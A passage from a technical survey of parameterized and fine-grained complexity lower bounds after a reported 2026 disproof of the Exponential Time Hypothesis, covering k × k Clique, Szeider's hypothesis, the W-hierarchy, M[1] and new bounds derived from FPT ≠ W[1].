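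With c = 1, the reduction to Graph Homomorphism would exclude time 2^(o(n)), where the exponent is only a logarithmic factor smaller than the old one. Choosing c is difficult because an improvement in the power of the logarithm could refute Li's hypothesis for a given c, whereas SH does not specify a particular rate. Majdoddin's limit on algorithms that merge a grid of nodes still allows exponents down to about L/log L, so a better version of the technique that refuted ETH could also refute Li's hypothesis for values of c between 1/2 and 1.

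## Problems whose exponent contains a logarithm

SH does not distinguish exponents that differ by a logarithmic factor, and some of the old lower bounds concerned only such a factor. Lokshtanov, Marx and Saurabh (2019), in *Slightly Superexponential Parameterized Problems*, studied problems whose best known algorithms take time 2^(O(k log k)), or equivalently k^(O(k)), times a polynomial. They proved that ETH rules out improving this factor to 2^(O(k)) for several of them. The difference is large even for small k. With k = 16, 2^k is 65,536 and k^k is about 1.8 · 10^19.

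A factor of k^k appears when an algorithm makes k decisions with k options each, or goes through all ways of ordering k objects. Better algorithms often remove it. In 1985 Burkhard Monien found cycles of length k in time k! times a polynomial, and ten years later Noga Alon, Raphael Yuster and Uri Zwick reduced the k! to 2^(O(k)). For Feedback Vertex Set with a budget of k deletions, the factor fell from k^(O(k)) in 1995 to 4^k in 2000. The ETH bounds identified problems for which researchers had little reason to seek such an improvement.

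### From 3-SAT to k × k Clique

These bounds start from an artificial problem called k × k Clique. The input is a graph whose vertices are the cells of a grid with k rows and k columns, and the task is to decide whether the graph has a clique with exactly one cell from each row. Each row can represent an unknown and each column a possible value, with edges joining compatible choices. With k choices in each of k rows, an algorithm that tries every combination checks k^k of them, and each check takes only about k² steps.

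The reduction from 3-SAT first turns a sparse formula into a graph H that has a proper 3-coloring exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The number n of vertices in H is proportional to the size of the formula. The next steps pack these vertices into the grid:

1. Divide the vertices of H into k blocks of about log₃ k vertices. Each block becomes a row.
2. List the proper 3-colorings of each block. There are at most about 3^(log₃ k) = k of them, so each one gets its own cell in the row.
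3. Join two cells in different rows if their colorings are compatible, meaning that no edge of H between the two blocks has the same color at both ends.

A clique with one cell per row picks a coloring for every block, and these colorings are pairwise compatible, so together they form a proper coloring of H. Conversely, every proper coloring of H gives such a clique. Reducing through 3-coloring is convenient because an edge of H involves at most two blocks, whereas a clause could involve three if the formula's variables were grouped directly.

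If H has 324 vertices, for example, they can be split into 81 blocks of four. Each block has at most 3^4 = 81 colorings, so an 81 × 81 grid can hold them all, with one row per block. Choosing one cell from each row gives 81^81 = 3^324 combinations, exactly the number of ways to assign three colors to 324 vertices. The grid has a quarter as many rows as H has vertices, but each row offers 81 options instead of three.

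In general n is proportional to k log k. An algorithm for k × k Clique that runs in time 2^(o(k log k)) would therefore find 3-colorings in time 2^(o(n)), and ETH would fail by the sparsification lemma. So under ETH, trying all k^k combinations was optimal up to a constant factor in the exponent.

### How SH loses the logarithm

Let s again be the number of variables plus clauses in the formula. Since k log k is proportional to s, k is proportional to s/log s. The table shows the running times for 3-SAT that various algorithms for k × k Clique would give.

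| Running time for k × k Clique | Resulting time for 3-SAT | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 2^(O(k log k)) | 2^(O(s)) | None, since trying all combinations is this fast |
| 2^(O(k√log k)) | 2^(O(s/√log s)) | None, since the October 2026 algorithms are this fast |
| 2^(O(k)) | 2^(O(s/log s)) | Faster than the October algorithms, but consistent with SH |
| 2^(O(k^(1−ε))) | 2^(O(s^(1−ε))) | SH is false |

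SH rules out only the running times in the last row, so it does not determine whether k^k can be improved to 2^k. As with Graph Homomorphism, the reduction shows that removing the factor of log k from the exponent would give a saving of only log s for 3-SAT, which is too small to refute SH.

The loss in the second row of the table is unrelated to SH. A 2^(O(k√log k)) algorithm for k × k Clique would once have refuted ETH. Now it would imply nothing new about 3-SAT, so the reduction is no longer evidence against such an algorithm.

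### Szeider's hypothesis and what it recovers

On 30 October 2026, four days after OpenAI announced its disproof, Stefan Szeider proposed assuming the lost bound directly. Szeider's technical note *After ETH: the k × k Clique Hypothesis* hypothesizes that no deterministic algorithm solves k × k Clique in time 2^(o(k log k)). The reductions from k × k Clique to other problems did not depend on ETH, so under this hypothesis they still give the old bounds, including the logarithm in the exponent. Molter names Line Distortion, Vertex-Disjoint Paths and Cycle Packing among the problems for which Szeider recovers these bounds.

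Line Distortion asks whether one can place the vertices of a graph at whole-number positions on a line so that the distance between any two is at least their distance in the graph and at most d times as large. A cycle of four vertices needs d = 3. If its vertices stand in order at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3, the first and last are neighbors in the graph but three apart on the line, and no other placement does better. Roughly speaking, an algorithm can sweep along the line and store the arrangement of the vertices near its current position. About d vertices matter at any moment, and they can stand in d! orders, which explains the known running time of 2^(O(d log d)) times a polynomial. The hypothesis rules out a running time of 2^(o(d log d)) times a polynomial.

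In Vertex-Disjoint Paths, the input is a graph with several pairs of vertices, and the task is to connect each pair by a path so that no two paths share a vertex. Cycle Packing asks for a given number of cycles that share no vertices. For both problems, suppose that the input includes a path decomposition of width p. A partial solution in the dynamic program consists of path fragments that end in the bag. The algorithm must record which vertices of the bag it has used and which ends belong to the same fragment. Otherwise it might connect the wrong pair or fail to detect that a fragment has closed into a cycle. Twenty vertices have about a million subsets but 654,729,075 pairings. The number of pairings grows like 2^(Θ(p log p)), where Θ means "proportional to", and the hypothesis rules out time 2^(o(p log p)) for both problems. Since a graph's treewidth never exceeds its pathwidth, the same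 holds with treewidth as the parameter.

Orders and pairings use each object only once, whereas a clique in k × k Clique may use the same column many times. Lokshtanov and colleagues therefore use an intermediate version of the problem that also requires one cell from each column. They move every cell to a random column of its row and discard cells that land in the same place. With probability at least e^(−2k), a clique survives with all its cells in different columns, so 2^(O(k)) attempts are enough to find one. They also show how to do this without randomness.

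A factor of 2^(O(k)) is negligible compared with k^k. Under SH it would be too large, because k is about s/log s and the transfer theorem allows a reduction only 2^(O(s^α)) steps for some α < 1. Brunner and colleagues use a more direct reduction, which gives each variable its own row, to prove the weaker bound on Vertex-Disjoint Paths under SH.

The hypothesis also implies the old lower bound for finding a k-vertex clique in an n-vertex graph, and therefore FPT ≠ W[1]. Molter proves that this weaker assumption is enough for slightly weaker versions of all three bounds above.

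### Why the October algorithms do not refute it

A 3-SAT algorithm could refute the hypothesis if one could write k × k Clique as a small enough formula, but Molter notes that the direct encodings either use too many variables or need clauses of growing width. Using one variable per cell takes k² variables, which for k = 1,024 is about a million, compared with k log₂ k = 10,240.

Numbering the columns in binary takes only log₂ k bits per row, or k log₂ k variables in total, which would be few enough. But the October bound applies only to clauses of fixed width, and a clause that rules out two incompatible cells must include all the bits of both rows, or 20 literals when k = 1,024. Splitting these clauses adds several variables per clause, and the counting trick that worked for Dominating Set adds about one. There can be close to k^4/2 such clauses, so either method produces far too many variables.

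Wide constraints alone do not rule out a subexponential algorithm. In *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026) derive a more general algorithm from OpenAI's and Anthropic's proofs. Its running time is 2^(O(n/√log n)) times a polynomial even if each constraint is a circuit that reads up to n^0.9 of the n variables, provided that the average variable occurs in only a constant number of constraints. k × k Clique can violate this condition because every pair of rows can have its own constraint, so each bit can occur in k−1 of them.

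Strassle and Subercaseaux use their algorithm to remove a logarithm from a different problem. The standard formula for t steps of a nondeterministic Turing machine has on the order of t log t variables, too many for the October algorithm to help. They instead cut the computation into stretches of b steps, divide the machine's tapes into blocks of b cells, and try all 2^(O(t/b)) ways the machine could move between blocks. For each way, O(t) variables suffice, and no variable occurs in more than two constraints. This gives a deterministic simulation in time 2^(O(t/√log t)). The method works because each stretch of the computation depends on only a few others, which is not true of the rows in k × k Clique.

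The network method does help when few rows constrain each other. Two rows conflict if some cell of one is not adjacent to some cell of the other. Only conflicting pairs need a test, so if p pairs conflict, a network built like the one for 3-SAT has on the order of p log k shared bits. By OpenAI's theorem, a network with S shared bits takes time 2^(O(S/√log S)), which here is 2^(O(p√log k)). This is faster than 2^(Θ(k log k)) if p grows more slowly than k√log k, which is the special case that Szeider identified. For k = 1,024, with all constants set to 1, p would have to stay below about 3,200, so each row could conflict with an average of about six of the other 1,023.

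The grids that come from 3-SAT formulas have more conflicts than this. A sparse graph H has a number of edges proportional to n, so up to about k log k pairs of rows conflict. On such a grid the network method is slower than trying all combinations. But the October algorithms can color the original graph H in time 2^(O(n/√log n)), which equals 2^(O(k√log k)). The grids used to prove the old lower bound are therefore no longer evidence that k × k Clique is hard. If Szeider's hypothesis is true, the hard instances must be other grids.

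### Is one chosen problem a safe foundation?

One argument for the hypothesis is that k × k Clique is less artificial than it looks. Any puzzle with k unknowns, k possible values for each, and conditions on pairs of unknowns is an instance of it. Graph Homomorphism on graphs with n vertices is one such puzzle, with a row for each vertex of the first graph and a column for each vertex of the second. A 2^(o(k log k)) algorithm for k × k Clique would therefore solve Graph Homomorphism in 2^(o(n log n)) time, reducing the exponent by more than a constant factor compared with trying all n^n maps.

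The hypothesis has also survived a related disproof. In November 2026 Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Or Zamir refuted the k-Clique Hypothesis with a faster algorithm for finding k-cliques in large graphs. A k × k grid has k² vertices, so an algorithm that takes n^(ck) steps on n vertices takes 2^(2ck log k) steps on the grid. As Brunner and colleagues point out, a smaller c reduces only the constant in front of k log k.

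On the other side is the record of similar assumptions in 2026. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) printed a text, written two years earlier, about why people believe such assumptions. It gives two reasons to believe P ≠ NP. Many people have failed to find a polynomial-time algorithm for SAT, and such an algorithm would solve every problem in NP. The text calls the second reason more compelling, and regrets that nothing similar exists for two well-known conjectures about problems solvable in polynomial time:

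- 3SUM, the problem of finding three of n integers that add up to zero, has no algorithm much faster than n² steps.
- All Pairs Shortest Paths, the problem of finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n vertices, has none much faster than n³ steps.

For each conjecture, researchers knew 15 to 20 problems where a faster algorithm for any one would give faster algorithms for all the others. Both conjectures are now false, and the post describes the old text as dated.

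The k × k Clique Hypothesis also lacks the second kind of support, because no theorem shows that a 2^(o(k log k)) algorithm would speed up a whole class of problems like NP. The reduction from 3-SAT used to provide this support. It still does so against a 2^(O(k)) algorithm, which would improve on the best algorithms for 3-SAT, but not against smaller improvements.

The Hyperclique Hypothesis, which is also false, shows how weak the remaining kinds of evidence can be. It concerns hypergraphs whose edges each join h vertices, for some fixed h ≥ 3. The hypothesis is that no algorithm can find k vertices of which every h form an edge much faster than by trying all sets of k vertices, about n^k of them. *The 3-Uniform Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why this seemed believable. Attempts to adapt the matrix multiplication method that works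 for ordinary cliques had failed, and known reductions showed that a faster algorithm would also give speedups nobody expected for other problems, including Max-h-SAT.

In November 2026 Chan and colleagues found an algorithm substantially faster than n^4 for finding hypercliques with four vertices and edges of size three. Fischer's *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) gave one for all k > h that takes n^((1−ε)k) steps, where ε > 0 depends only on h, and credited the result almost entirely to AI. The implausible consequence then turned out to be true as well. *Finding Hypercliques Faster Than Brute Force* (2026) also refuted the hypothesis that Max-k-SAT takes close to 2^n steps. Its algorithm covers the dense formulas that the October algorithms don't help with. The argument that a fast algorithm for k × k Clique would also speed up Graph Homomorphism is of the same type, so it deserves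 limited weight.

Szeider's hypothesis is still useful for comparing problems. A 2^(o(d log d)) algorithm for Line Distortion would give a new algorithm for k × k Clique, whether or not the hypothesis is plausible. But the hypothesis is a much weaker reason to believe that no such Line Distortion algorithm exists than ETH seemed to be before October.

The hypothesis is risky partly because it is so precise. Any saving that grows with k, however slowly, would refute it, just as saving a factor of about √log n in the exponent refuted ETH. A safer assumption would be that k × k Clique has no 2^(O(k)) algorithm. This would still be enough to answer the question that Lokshtanov and colleagues originally asked, because their reductions enlarge the parameter by only a constant factor. An algorithm with running time 2^(O(k√log k)) would refute Szeider's hypothesis but not the safer assumption. To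 refute the safer assumption, someone would have to solve 3-SAT in time 2^(O(s/log s)), a larger saving than either OpenAI or Anthropic achieved.

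## Finding cliques and the W-hierarchy

Each row of a k × k grid has only k options, but in the ordinary Clique problem the number of vertices n can be enormous even when the clique size k is 10. Parameterized complexity uses Clique as its standard hard problem, much as classical complexity theory uses 3-SAT. The disproof of ETH removed the support for the usual estimate of how much time Clique takes, but it did not change which problems count as hard in parameterized complexity.

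### W[1]-hardness

An FPT reduction turns an instance with parameter k into an instance of another problem with the same answer. It runs in time f(k) times a polynomial in the input length, and the new parameter is at most g(k), where f and g are computable functions. W[1] is the class of problems that have an FPT reduction to Clique. A problem is W[1]-hard if Clique has an FPT reduction to it.

Independent Set with parameter k is W[1]-hard, because it is Clique with edges and non-edges swapped. An independent set of size k corresponds to a vertex cover of size n − k, which depends on n, so this correspondence is not an FPT reduction from Independent Set to Vertex Cover. Vertex Cover can therefore be in FPT even though all three problems are NP-complete. The W-hierarchy consists of W[1] and the classes above it, W[2], W[3] and so on. Dominating Set is one of the hardest problems in W[2].

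If any W[1]-hard problem were in FPT, Clique would be too. The assumption FPT ≠ W[1] means that Clique is not in FPT. These definitions and reductions do not involve ETH, so a W[1]-hardness proof still shows, as it did before October 2026, that a problem is not in FPT unless FPT = W[1].

*Strong Backdoor to Forests is FPT* (Bilyk, Munduzbaev and colleagues, 2026) contains both a W[1]-hardness proof and a bound of the kind that used to need ETH. It studies sets of k variables such that every way of fixing their values leaves an easy formula, meaning one where the graph linking variables to clauses has treewidth at most t. For every fixed t ≥ 2, finding such a set is W[1]-hard, even for 3-SAT formulas. For t = 1, the paper gives an algorithm that takes 2^(2^(O(k))) steps times the length of the formula. It also shows that reducing the first factor to 2^(2^(o(k))) would solve 3-SAT with N variables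 in time 2^(o(N/log N)), which would have contradicted ETH before October but would now only be faster than OpenAI's and Anthropic's algorithms.

### The exponent of n

FPT ≠ W[1] excludes running times of f(k) · n^c for Clique, where c is a constant. It is not known to exclude f(k) · n^(√k), which would be a huge improvement on the roughly n^k time needed to try all sets of k vertices. With n = 1,000 and k = 100, n^k is 10^300 and n^(√k) is 10^30. Jianer Chen and colleagues used ETH to exclude every running time of the form f(k) · n^(o(k)), so trying all sets seemed optimal up to a constant factor in the exponent.

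The proof resembles the reduction to k × k Clique, but with fewer rows and more cells in each. It again starts from a graph H to be 3-colored, splits its N vertices into k blocks, and turns the colorings of each block into the vertices of a new graph. This graph has at most n = k · 3^(N/k) vertices, and its k-cliques correspond to the proper 3-colorings of H. For N = 100 and k = 10, the new graph has up to 590,490 vertices. Brute force would have to try about 5 · 10^47 colorings of H, while a clique algorithm with running time n^(√k) would need about 10^18 steps.

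If k grows slowly enough with N, f(k) stays small while the saving in the exponent still grows without bound. An f(k) · n^(o(k)) algorithm for Clique would then find 3-colorings in time 2^(o(N)), contradicting ETH. Such 3-coloring algorithms now exist, so this argument no longer rules out the Clique algorithm. The argument for the lower bound on counting k-cliques, which relied on #ETH, failed in the same way.

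SH restores part of the bound. With blocks of √N vertices, k equals √N and the new graph has about 3^(√N) vertices. A clique algorithm with running time 2^k · n^(√k) would then color H in time 2^(O(N^(3/4))), which SH excludes. The same calculation excludes time 2^(k^c) · n^(O(k^(1−ε))) for all constants c and ε > 0. The calculation fails for an f such as a tower of exponentials, because k then has to grow so slowly that the saving is smaller than any fixed power of N.

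Szeider's k × k Clique Hypothesis restores the whole bound, and *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) lists two other conjectures with consequences for Clique. The k-SUM conjecture implies that finding a k-clique takes about n^(⌈k/2⌉) steps for constant k, but its k = 3 case is the 3SUM conjecture, which is now false. The Set-Cover Conjecture is roughly that finding the fewest given sets that cover N elements takes close to 2^N steps. Amir Abboud showed in 2019 that an n^(εk/log k)-time algorithm for Clique would refute it. This lower bound is weaker than the old one by a factor of log k in the exponent, but it does not depend on ETH.

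### The k-Clique hypothesis

The k-Clique hypothesis concerned the constant in front of k in the exponent of the running time. Matrix multiplication finds k-cliques faster than trying every set of k vertices. For k = 6, the algorithm builds a new graph with a vertex for every edge of the original, and joins two of these vertices if the four endpoints of their edges are all adjacent to each other. A triangle in the new graph is then a 6-clique in the original. In general, the new vertices stand for cliques of size k/3, and there are at most n^(k/3) of them.

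Detecting a triangle among M vertices takes about M^ω steps, where ω is the exponent of the fastest method for multiplying two M × M matrices. With M = n^(k/3), finding a k-clique among n vertices takes about n^(ωk/3) steps. *The Role of Regularity in (Hyper-)Clique Detection* (2025) gives an upper bound of 2.372 on ω, which makes the exponent about 0.79k. For a 6-clique among 1,000 vertices, this is about 10^14 steps instead of 10^18.

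Researchers conjectured, in two forms, that no algorithm could do better. *The Role of Regularity* assumes that no algorithm runs in time n^(ωk/3 − ε), which rules out saving even a small constant in the exponent. *Finding Small Satisfying Assignments Faster Than Brute Force* (2020) uses a weaker version that rules out only savings proportional to k, meaning running times of f(k) · n^((ω/3 − ε)k + c).

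*The k-Clique hypothesis is dead, for good* (Vassilevska Williams and Zamir, 2026) disproves both forms of the hypothesis. Brunner and colleagues' remark about k × k grids implies that the saving in the exponent is proportional to k, but the new exponent is still a constant times k. A running time of n^(o(k)) would require the factor in front of k to shrink toward zero as k grows. Fischer's algorithm for hypercliques has the same limitation.

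The table lists the running times for Clique that various assumptions excluded, from the smallest improvement to the largest.

| Running time for Clique | Excluded by | Assumption | Such an algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(k) · n^((ω/3 − ε)k + c) | k-Clique hypothesis | False | Exists |
| f(k) · n^(o(k)), for any computable f | ETH | False | Unknown |
| 2^(k^c) · n^(O(k^(1−ε))) | SH | Open | Unknown |
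| f(k) · n^c | FPT ≠ W[1] | Open | Unknown |

### Three versions of ETH and the class M[1]

ETH and FPT ≠ W[1] are closely related, but the exact relationship depends on how one states ETH. Yijia Chen, Kord Eickmeyer and Jörg Flum distinguished three versions, which differ in what a refutation has to provide:

- **Original ETH.** For some c > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(cn). A refutation may use a different algorithm for each c, and there need not be any method for finding the right one.
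- **Uniform ETH.** No single algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(o(n)).
- **Strongly uniform ETH.** No single algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(h(n)) with a computable function T such that h(n) ≤ n/j whenever n ≥ T(j).

When the number of variables n is at least the cutoff T(j), the exponent h is at most n/j. If a computable cutoff exists, h is "effectively" little-o of n, written o_eff(n). For example, the cutoff e^(j²) works for the exponent n/√(ln n), which is at most n/10 once n reaches about 2.7 · 10^43.

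The original version of ETH implies the uniform one, which implies the strongly uniform one, so the strongly uniform version is the hardest to refute. The October algorithms refute it too, because one can compute a cutoff from the explicit formulas for their running times.

Strongly uniform ETH is equivalent to FPT ≠ M[1]. The class M[1] consists of the problems that reduce to a padded version of 3-SAT, where the reduction may query the padded problem several times. An instance of the padded problem is a 3-SAT formula extended with meaningless symbols to length L, and its parameter k is the number of variables divided by log₂ L. Brute force therefore tries 2^(k log₂ L) = L^k assignments, much as it tries all sets of k vertices for Clique.

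The proof uses a 3-SAT algorithm that takes time 2^(h(n)) and has a computable cutoff T. If the padded formula has at least T(k) variables, the exponent is at most (k log₂ L)/k = log₂ L, so the algorithm takes at most L steps. If it has fewer variables, the time depends only on k. Together, these bounds put the padded problem in FPT.

In the other direction, we assume the padded problem has an algorithm with running time f(k) · L^c. We can pad a formula with n variables to length L of about 2^(n/k), which gives a running time of f(k) · 2^(cn/k). This is subexponential if k grows slowly enough with n, and because f is computable, we can compute a suitable k for each n.

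The disproof of ETH therefore implies FPT = M[1]. The resulting algorithm is useless in practice. For formulas with few clauses and the constant in the exponent set to 1, f(k) is about 2^(e^(k²)), which is 2^55 for k = 2 and 2^8103 for k = 3.

W[1] contains M[1], because one can divide k log₂ L variables into k blocks with about L assignments each and look for compatible assignments, one per block, as in the reduction to Clique above. Nobody has proved that M[1] contains W[1], so FPT ≠ W[1] remains open. ETH implies FPT ≠ W[1], and Molter notes that researchers had asked whether the converse holds. Since ETH is false, a proof of the converse would now show that FPT = W[1] and that Clique has an FPT algorithm.

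The disproof of ETH also removed one reason to believe FPT ≠ W[1]. The remaining evidence is that nobody has found an FPT algorithm for any W[1]-hard problem. In the fastest known algorithm for Clique, the exponent of n grows in proportion to k, but in an FPT algorithm it would have to stay constant. Making it constant would be a far larger improvement than the factor of roughly √log n that was enough to refute ETH.

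### Why a fast SAT algorithm does not find cliques faster

The binary encoding of k × k Clique also works for ordinary Clique. It uses k blocks of ⌈log₂ n⌉ bits, one block for each chosen vertex, and a clause for every forbidden pattern of bits.

For example, take a path with vertices 00, 01 and 10, in that order, and look for a clique of size 2. The first two bits, x₁ and x₂, name one vertex, and x₃ and x₄ name the other. Since no vertex is numbered 11, the formula needs the clause (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂). Vertices 00 and 10 are not adjacent, so the formula also needs the clause (x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ ¬x₃ ∨ x₄), which rules out 00 followed by 10.

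For a 10-clique among a million vertices, this formula has only 200 variables. But its clauses can have up to 40 literals, which, as with k × k Clique, is too wide for the October algorithms. There can also be about 4.5 · 10^13 clauses, one for every pair of blocks and every pair of vertices that cannot go together. Splitting them into clauses of width three would add more than 10^15 variables, and any algorithm whose exponent depends on that number would be far slower than trying all 2^200 assignments.

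Even a refutation of SH would not help through this encoding, because the formula's length is roughly n², and an exponent of, say, n^1.8 is still far larger than k log₂ n.

A 2003 result of Cai and Juedes implies that, if FPT ≠ W[1], CNF-SAT with m variables and clauses of any width has no algorithm running in time 2^(o_eff(m)) times a polynomial in the formula's length. Under this assumption, the old ETH bound for CNF-SAT in terms of variables survives almost unchanged. It survives because clauses can be wide, as was also the case for CNF-SETH.

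### Running-time bounds from FPT ≠ W[1]

The argument for CNF-SAT also works for other problems. In November 2026 Molter turned it into a general method and used it to prove seven new lower bounds. An ordinary FPT reduction must keep the new parameter below a function of k. Molter's method also lets it grow with log n:

1. Reduce Clique to the target problem so that the target's parameter p is at most g(k) · log₂ n. For CNF-SAT, p is the number of variables, k⌈log₂ n⌉.
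2. Assume that the target problem has an algorithm with running time 2^(h(p)) times a polynomial, where h is o_eff(p) with cutoff T.
3. Choose the saving j = g(k). If p is at least T(j), then h(p) ≤ p/g(k) ≤ log₂ n, so the factor 2^(h(p)) is at most n.
4. If p is below T(j), then h(p) is at most a number that depends only on k.

In both cases the reduction and the algorithm together solve Clique in time f(k) · n^(O(1)), which contradicts FPT ≠ W[1]. In the example with 200 bits, dividing the exponent by 10 gives 2^20, about the number of vertices.

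An exponent of cp for a constant c would not be enough, because it gives n^(c·g(k)), where the power of n still grows with k. The method therefore rules out subexponential dependence on p, but normally not an improvement from, say, 2^p to 1.9^p.

Step 4 is why the cutoff must be computable. With an ordinary little-o, a cutoff T(g(k)) still exists for each k, and the combined algorithm still works. But FPT requires a computable f(k) that covers the time spent on instances below the cutoff. If we can't compute the cutoff, we may have no computable bound on that time.

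This restriction matters little in practice. For an exponent such as p/log₂ log₂ p, the cutoff is 2^(2^j). The lower bound would fail to apply to an algorithm only if its saving grew more slowly than every unbounded, nondecreasing computable function.

### Independent Set and rank-width

The parameter in the exponent does not have to appear linearly. In the bound for rank-width, for example, it is squared.

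Rank-width is based on cuts, which divide the vertices of a graph into a left and a right part. Each cut has a table of zeros and ones, with a row for each left vertex, a column for each right vertex, and a 1 wherever the two are adjacent. The cut rank is the rank of this table modulo 2, which is the smallest number of rows that can produce all the others by addition modulo 2. The linear rank-width of a graph is the smallest p for which the vertices can be lined up so that every cut through the line has rank at most p. Rank-width uses a tree instead of a line and is never larger. In a graph with N vertices that are all adjacent to each other, every table contains only ones, so the linear rank-width is 1, although the treewidth is N − 1.

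An algorithm for Independent Set can move along the line from left to right. At each cut, it has to store which vertices on the right are adjacent to a chosen vertex on the left. This information depends only on the span of the chosen vertices' rows. If the rank is p, there are about 2^(p²/4) possible spans, which is more than 2^100 for p = 20. The algorithm therefore runs in time 2^(O(p²)) times a polynomial.

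Under ETH this was optimal up to the constant, because Bergougnoux, Korhonen and Nederlof's reduction keeps even the linear rank-width at O(√s). Molter obtains the same trade-off for the bits that specify a clique, so p² is at most g(k) · log₂ n. The proof orders the graph's vertices clause by clause, and row by row within each clause, so the many clauses lengthen the ordering without raising the rank of the cuts.

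The same transfer argument works with p² in place of p. If FPT ≠ W[1], Independent Set has no algorithm with running time 2^(o_eff(p²)) times a polynomial. The bound holds for rank-width too. Unlike the bound from SH, it excludes an exponent of p²/log p.

### Chromatic Number and vertex cover number

The vertex cover number p of a graph is the size of its smallest vertex cover. The best known algorithms for Chromatic Number in terms of p take time 2^(O(p log p)) times a polynomial, and ETH ruled out 2^(o(p log p)). Molter proves that FPT ≠ W[1] rules out 2^(O(p)). The proof works because the reduction keeps p below 4 log₂ n + f(k), where the factor in front of log n does not depend on k. So 2^(cp) is at most 2^(c·f(k)) · n^(4c), which is fixed-parameter time for every constant c.

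The reduction has to fit k vertex names of about log₂ n bits each into a graph whose vertex cover number is only about 4 log₂ n. It starts from Multicolored Clique, in which the vertices are divided into k classes and the clique must contain one vertex from each. The names of the chosen vertices form the rows of a table. With k = 2 and the names 0110 and 1100, the columns are 01, 11, 10 and 00. Molter's algorithm guesses how often each column occurs, and the coloring determines their order. Here each column occurs once, so there are 24 possible orders.

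To keep the number of guesses small, Molter divides the table into blocks of b = 4^(k+1) columns and guesses the counts for each block separately. There are only 2^k different columns, so all blocks together need fewer than 2^(b+1) · n guesses. Each guess gives one instance of Chromatic Number, and the clique exists exactly when at least one of these instances can be colored with the allowed number of colors.

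Within a block, every position gets a different color from a fixed set, and each color stands for one of the guessed columns. A proper coloring therefore orders the columns. An ordering of b objects encodes about b log₂ b bits. Since log₂ b is 2k + 2, a single position can encode all k bits of its column. Further vertices make a proper coloring impossible if any pair of names belongs to nonadjacent vertices. There are very many of these further vertices, but no two of them are adjacent, so they can all stay outside the vertex cover.

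Molter's bound is weaker than the old one by a logarithmic factor. It does not rule out running times such as 2^(O(p log log p)), which ETH ruled out. But FPT ≠ W[1] gives a stronger bound than SH, which rules out only 2^(O(p^(1−ε))) for this problem.

### Other bounds

Molter's remaining five bounds come from one intermediate problem, Permutation Hitting. Given sets of cells in a D × D grid, the task is to choose one cell in each row and each column so that every set contains a chosen cell.

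The reduction to Permutation Hitting packs bits into groups, as the reduction to k × k Clique does with colors. For m bits, each group has about (log₂ m)/2 bits and therefore at most √m possible values. For example, 65,536 bits form 8,192 groups with 256 possible values each. The number of groups is proportional to m/log m, so D log D is at most g(k) · log₂ n. Permutation Hitting therefore has no algorithm with running time 2^(o_eff(D log D)), and reductions extend this bound to problems about paths, cycles and distances.

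The table compares these bounds with the old ones and includes four that Molter derives from earlier reductions. All running times may include a polynomial factor in the input length. Molter also recovers a range of bounds for treewidth.

| Problem | Parameter | Excluded under ETH | Excluded if FPT ≠ W[1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Set | Linear rank-width p | 2^(o(p²)) | 2^(o_eff(p²)) |
| Chromatic Number | Vertex cover number p | 2^(o(p log p)) | 2^(O(p)) |
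| Permutation Hitting | Grid size D | 2^(o(D log D)) | 2^(o_eff(D log D)) |
| Vertex-Disjoint Paths | Width p of a given path decomposition | 2^(o(p log p)) | 2^(o_eff(p log p)) |
| Cycle Packing | Width p of a given path decomposition | 2^(o(p log p)) | 2^(o_eff(p log p)) |
| Maximum Cycle Cover: covering all vertices with as many disjoint cycles as possible | Width p of a given path decomposition | 2^(o(p log p)) | 2^(o_eff(p log p)) |
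| Line Distortion | Distortion d | 2^(o(d log d)) | 2^(o_eff(d log d)) |
| CNF-SAT | Number of variables n | 2^(o(n)) | 2^(o_eff(n)) |
| Closest String: finding a string that differs from each given string in at most d places | Distance d | 2^(o(d log d)) | 2^(o_eff(d)) |
| Integer Programming Feasibility | Number of equations p | 2^(o(p log p)) | 2^(o_eff(p)) |
| Distinct Vectors: choosing p columns of a binary table so that all rows stay different | Column budget p | 2^(O(2^(γp))) for γ < 1/2 | 2^(o_eff(2^p)) |

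Line Distortion and the problems on paths and cycles keep their logarithm under the safer assumption, as they do under Szeider's riskier hypothesis, but the cutoffs must then be computable. The derivations for Closest String and Integer Programming Feasibility lose the logarithm.

For Distinct Vectors, the new bound is stronger than the old one. The reduction uses p columns, where p is about log₂ log₂ n plus a number that depends on k, so 2^p is at most g(k) · log₂ n. This rules out a running time of 2^(O(2^(γp))) for every γ below 1, whereas the published ETH bound stopped at γ = 1/2. The new bound assumes FPT ≠ W[1], which ETH implies, so it could also have been proved under ETH.

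### Hitting Set keeps the bound that Clique lost

In the Hitting Set problem, the task is to choose k of r elements so that every given set contains a chosen one. For this and some other problems, FPT ≠ W[1] even excludes running times of the form f(k) · r^(o(k)) times a polynomial in the input length, provided the functions meet computability conditions. Jianer Chen and colleagues proved this in the same line of work as the ETH bound for Clique.

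The binary encoding shows why. We divide the k⌈log₂ n⌉ bits that name a clique into K groups, where K is much larger than k. With 200 bits and K = 100, each group has two bits and four possible values. We create an element for every value of every group and require the solution to contain one element per group. For each forbidden pattern of bits, we add the set of all elements that conflict with it. A solution of size K then names a clique.

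The number of elements, r, is only about K · n^(k/K), so an algorithm that runs in time r^(K/k) or less takes time bounded by a function of K times a polynomial in n. An r^(o(K)) algorithm is this fast once K is large enough compared with k. The reduction can compute a suitable K from k, so Clique would be in FPT.

The same trick does not work with Clique as the target problem. After the regrouping, a single forbidden pair of vertices can involve bits from many groups. A set in Hitting Set can contain elements from all of these groups, but an edge in Clique relates only two choices.

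## Dynamic programming on tree decompositions

No other parameter has lower bounds as precise as those for treewidth. For many problems on graphs of treewidth t, the best algorithm takes time c^t times a polynomial for some constant c, and researchers had proved under SETH that nobody can lower c. SETH is false, but many of these bounds still hold under CNF-SETH alone because their proofs work for clauses of any width.

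### Where the base comes from

The dynamic program for Independent Set stores the size of the best partial solution for each subset of the current bag. On the cycle a–b–c–d with the bags {a, b, c} and {a, c, d}, it goes like this:

1. The bag {a, b, c} has five independent subsets: ∅, {a}, {b}, {c} and {a, c}. Their values are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 2.
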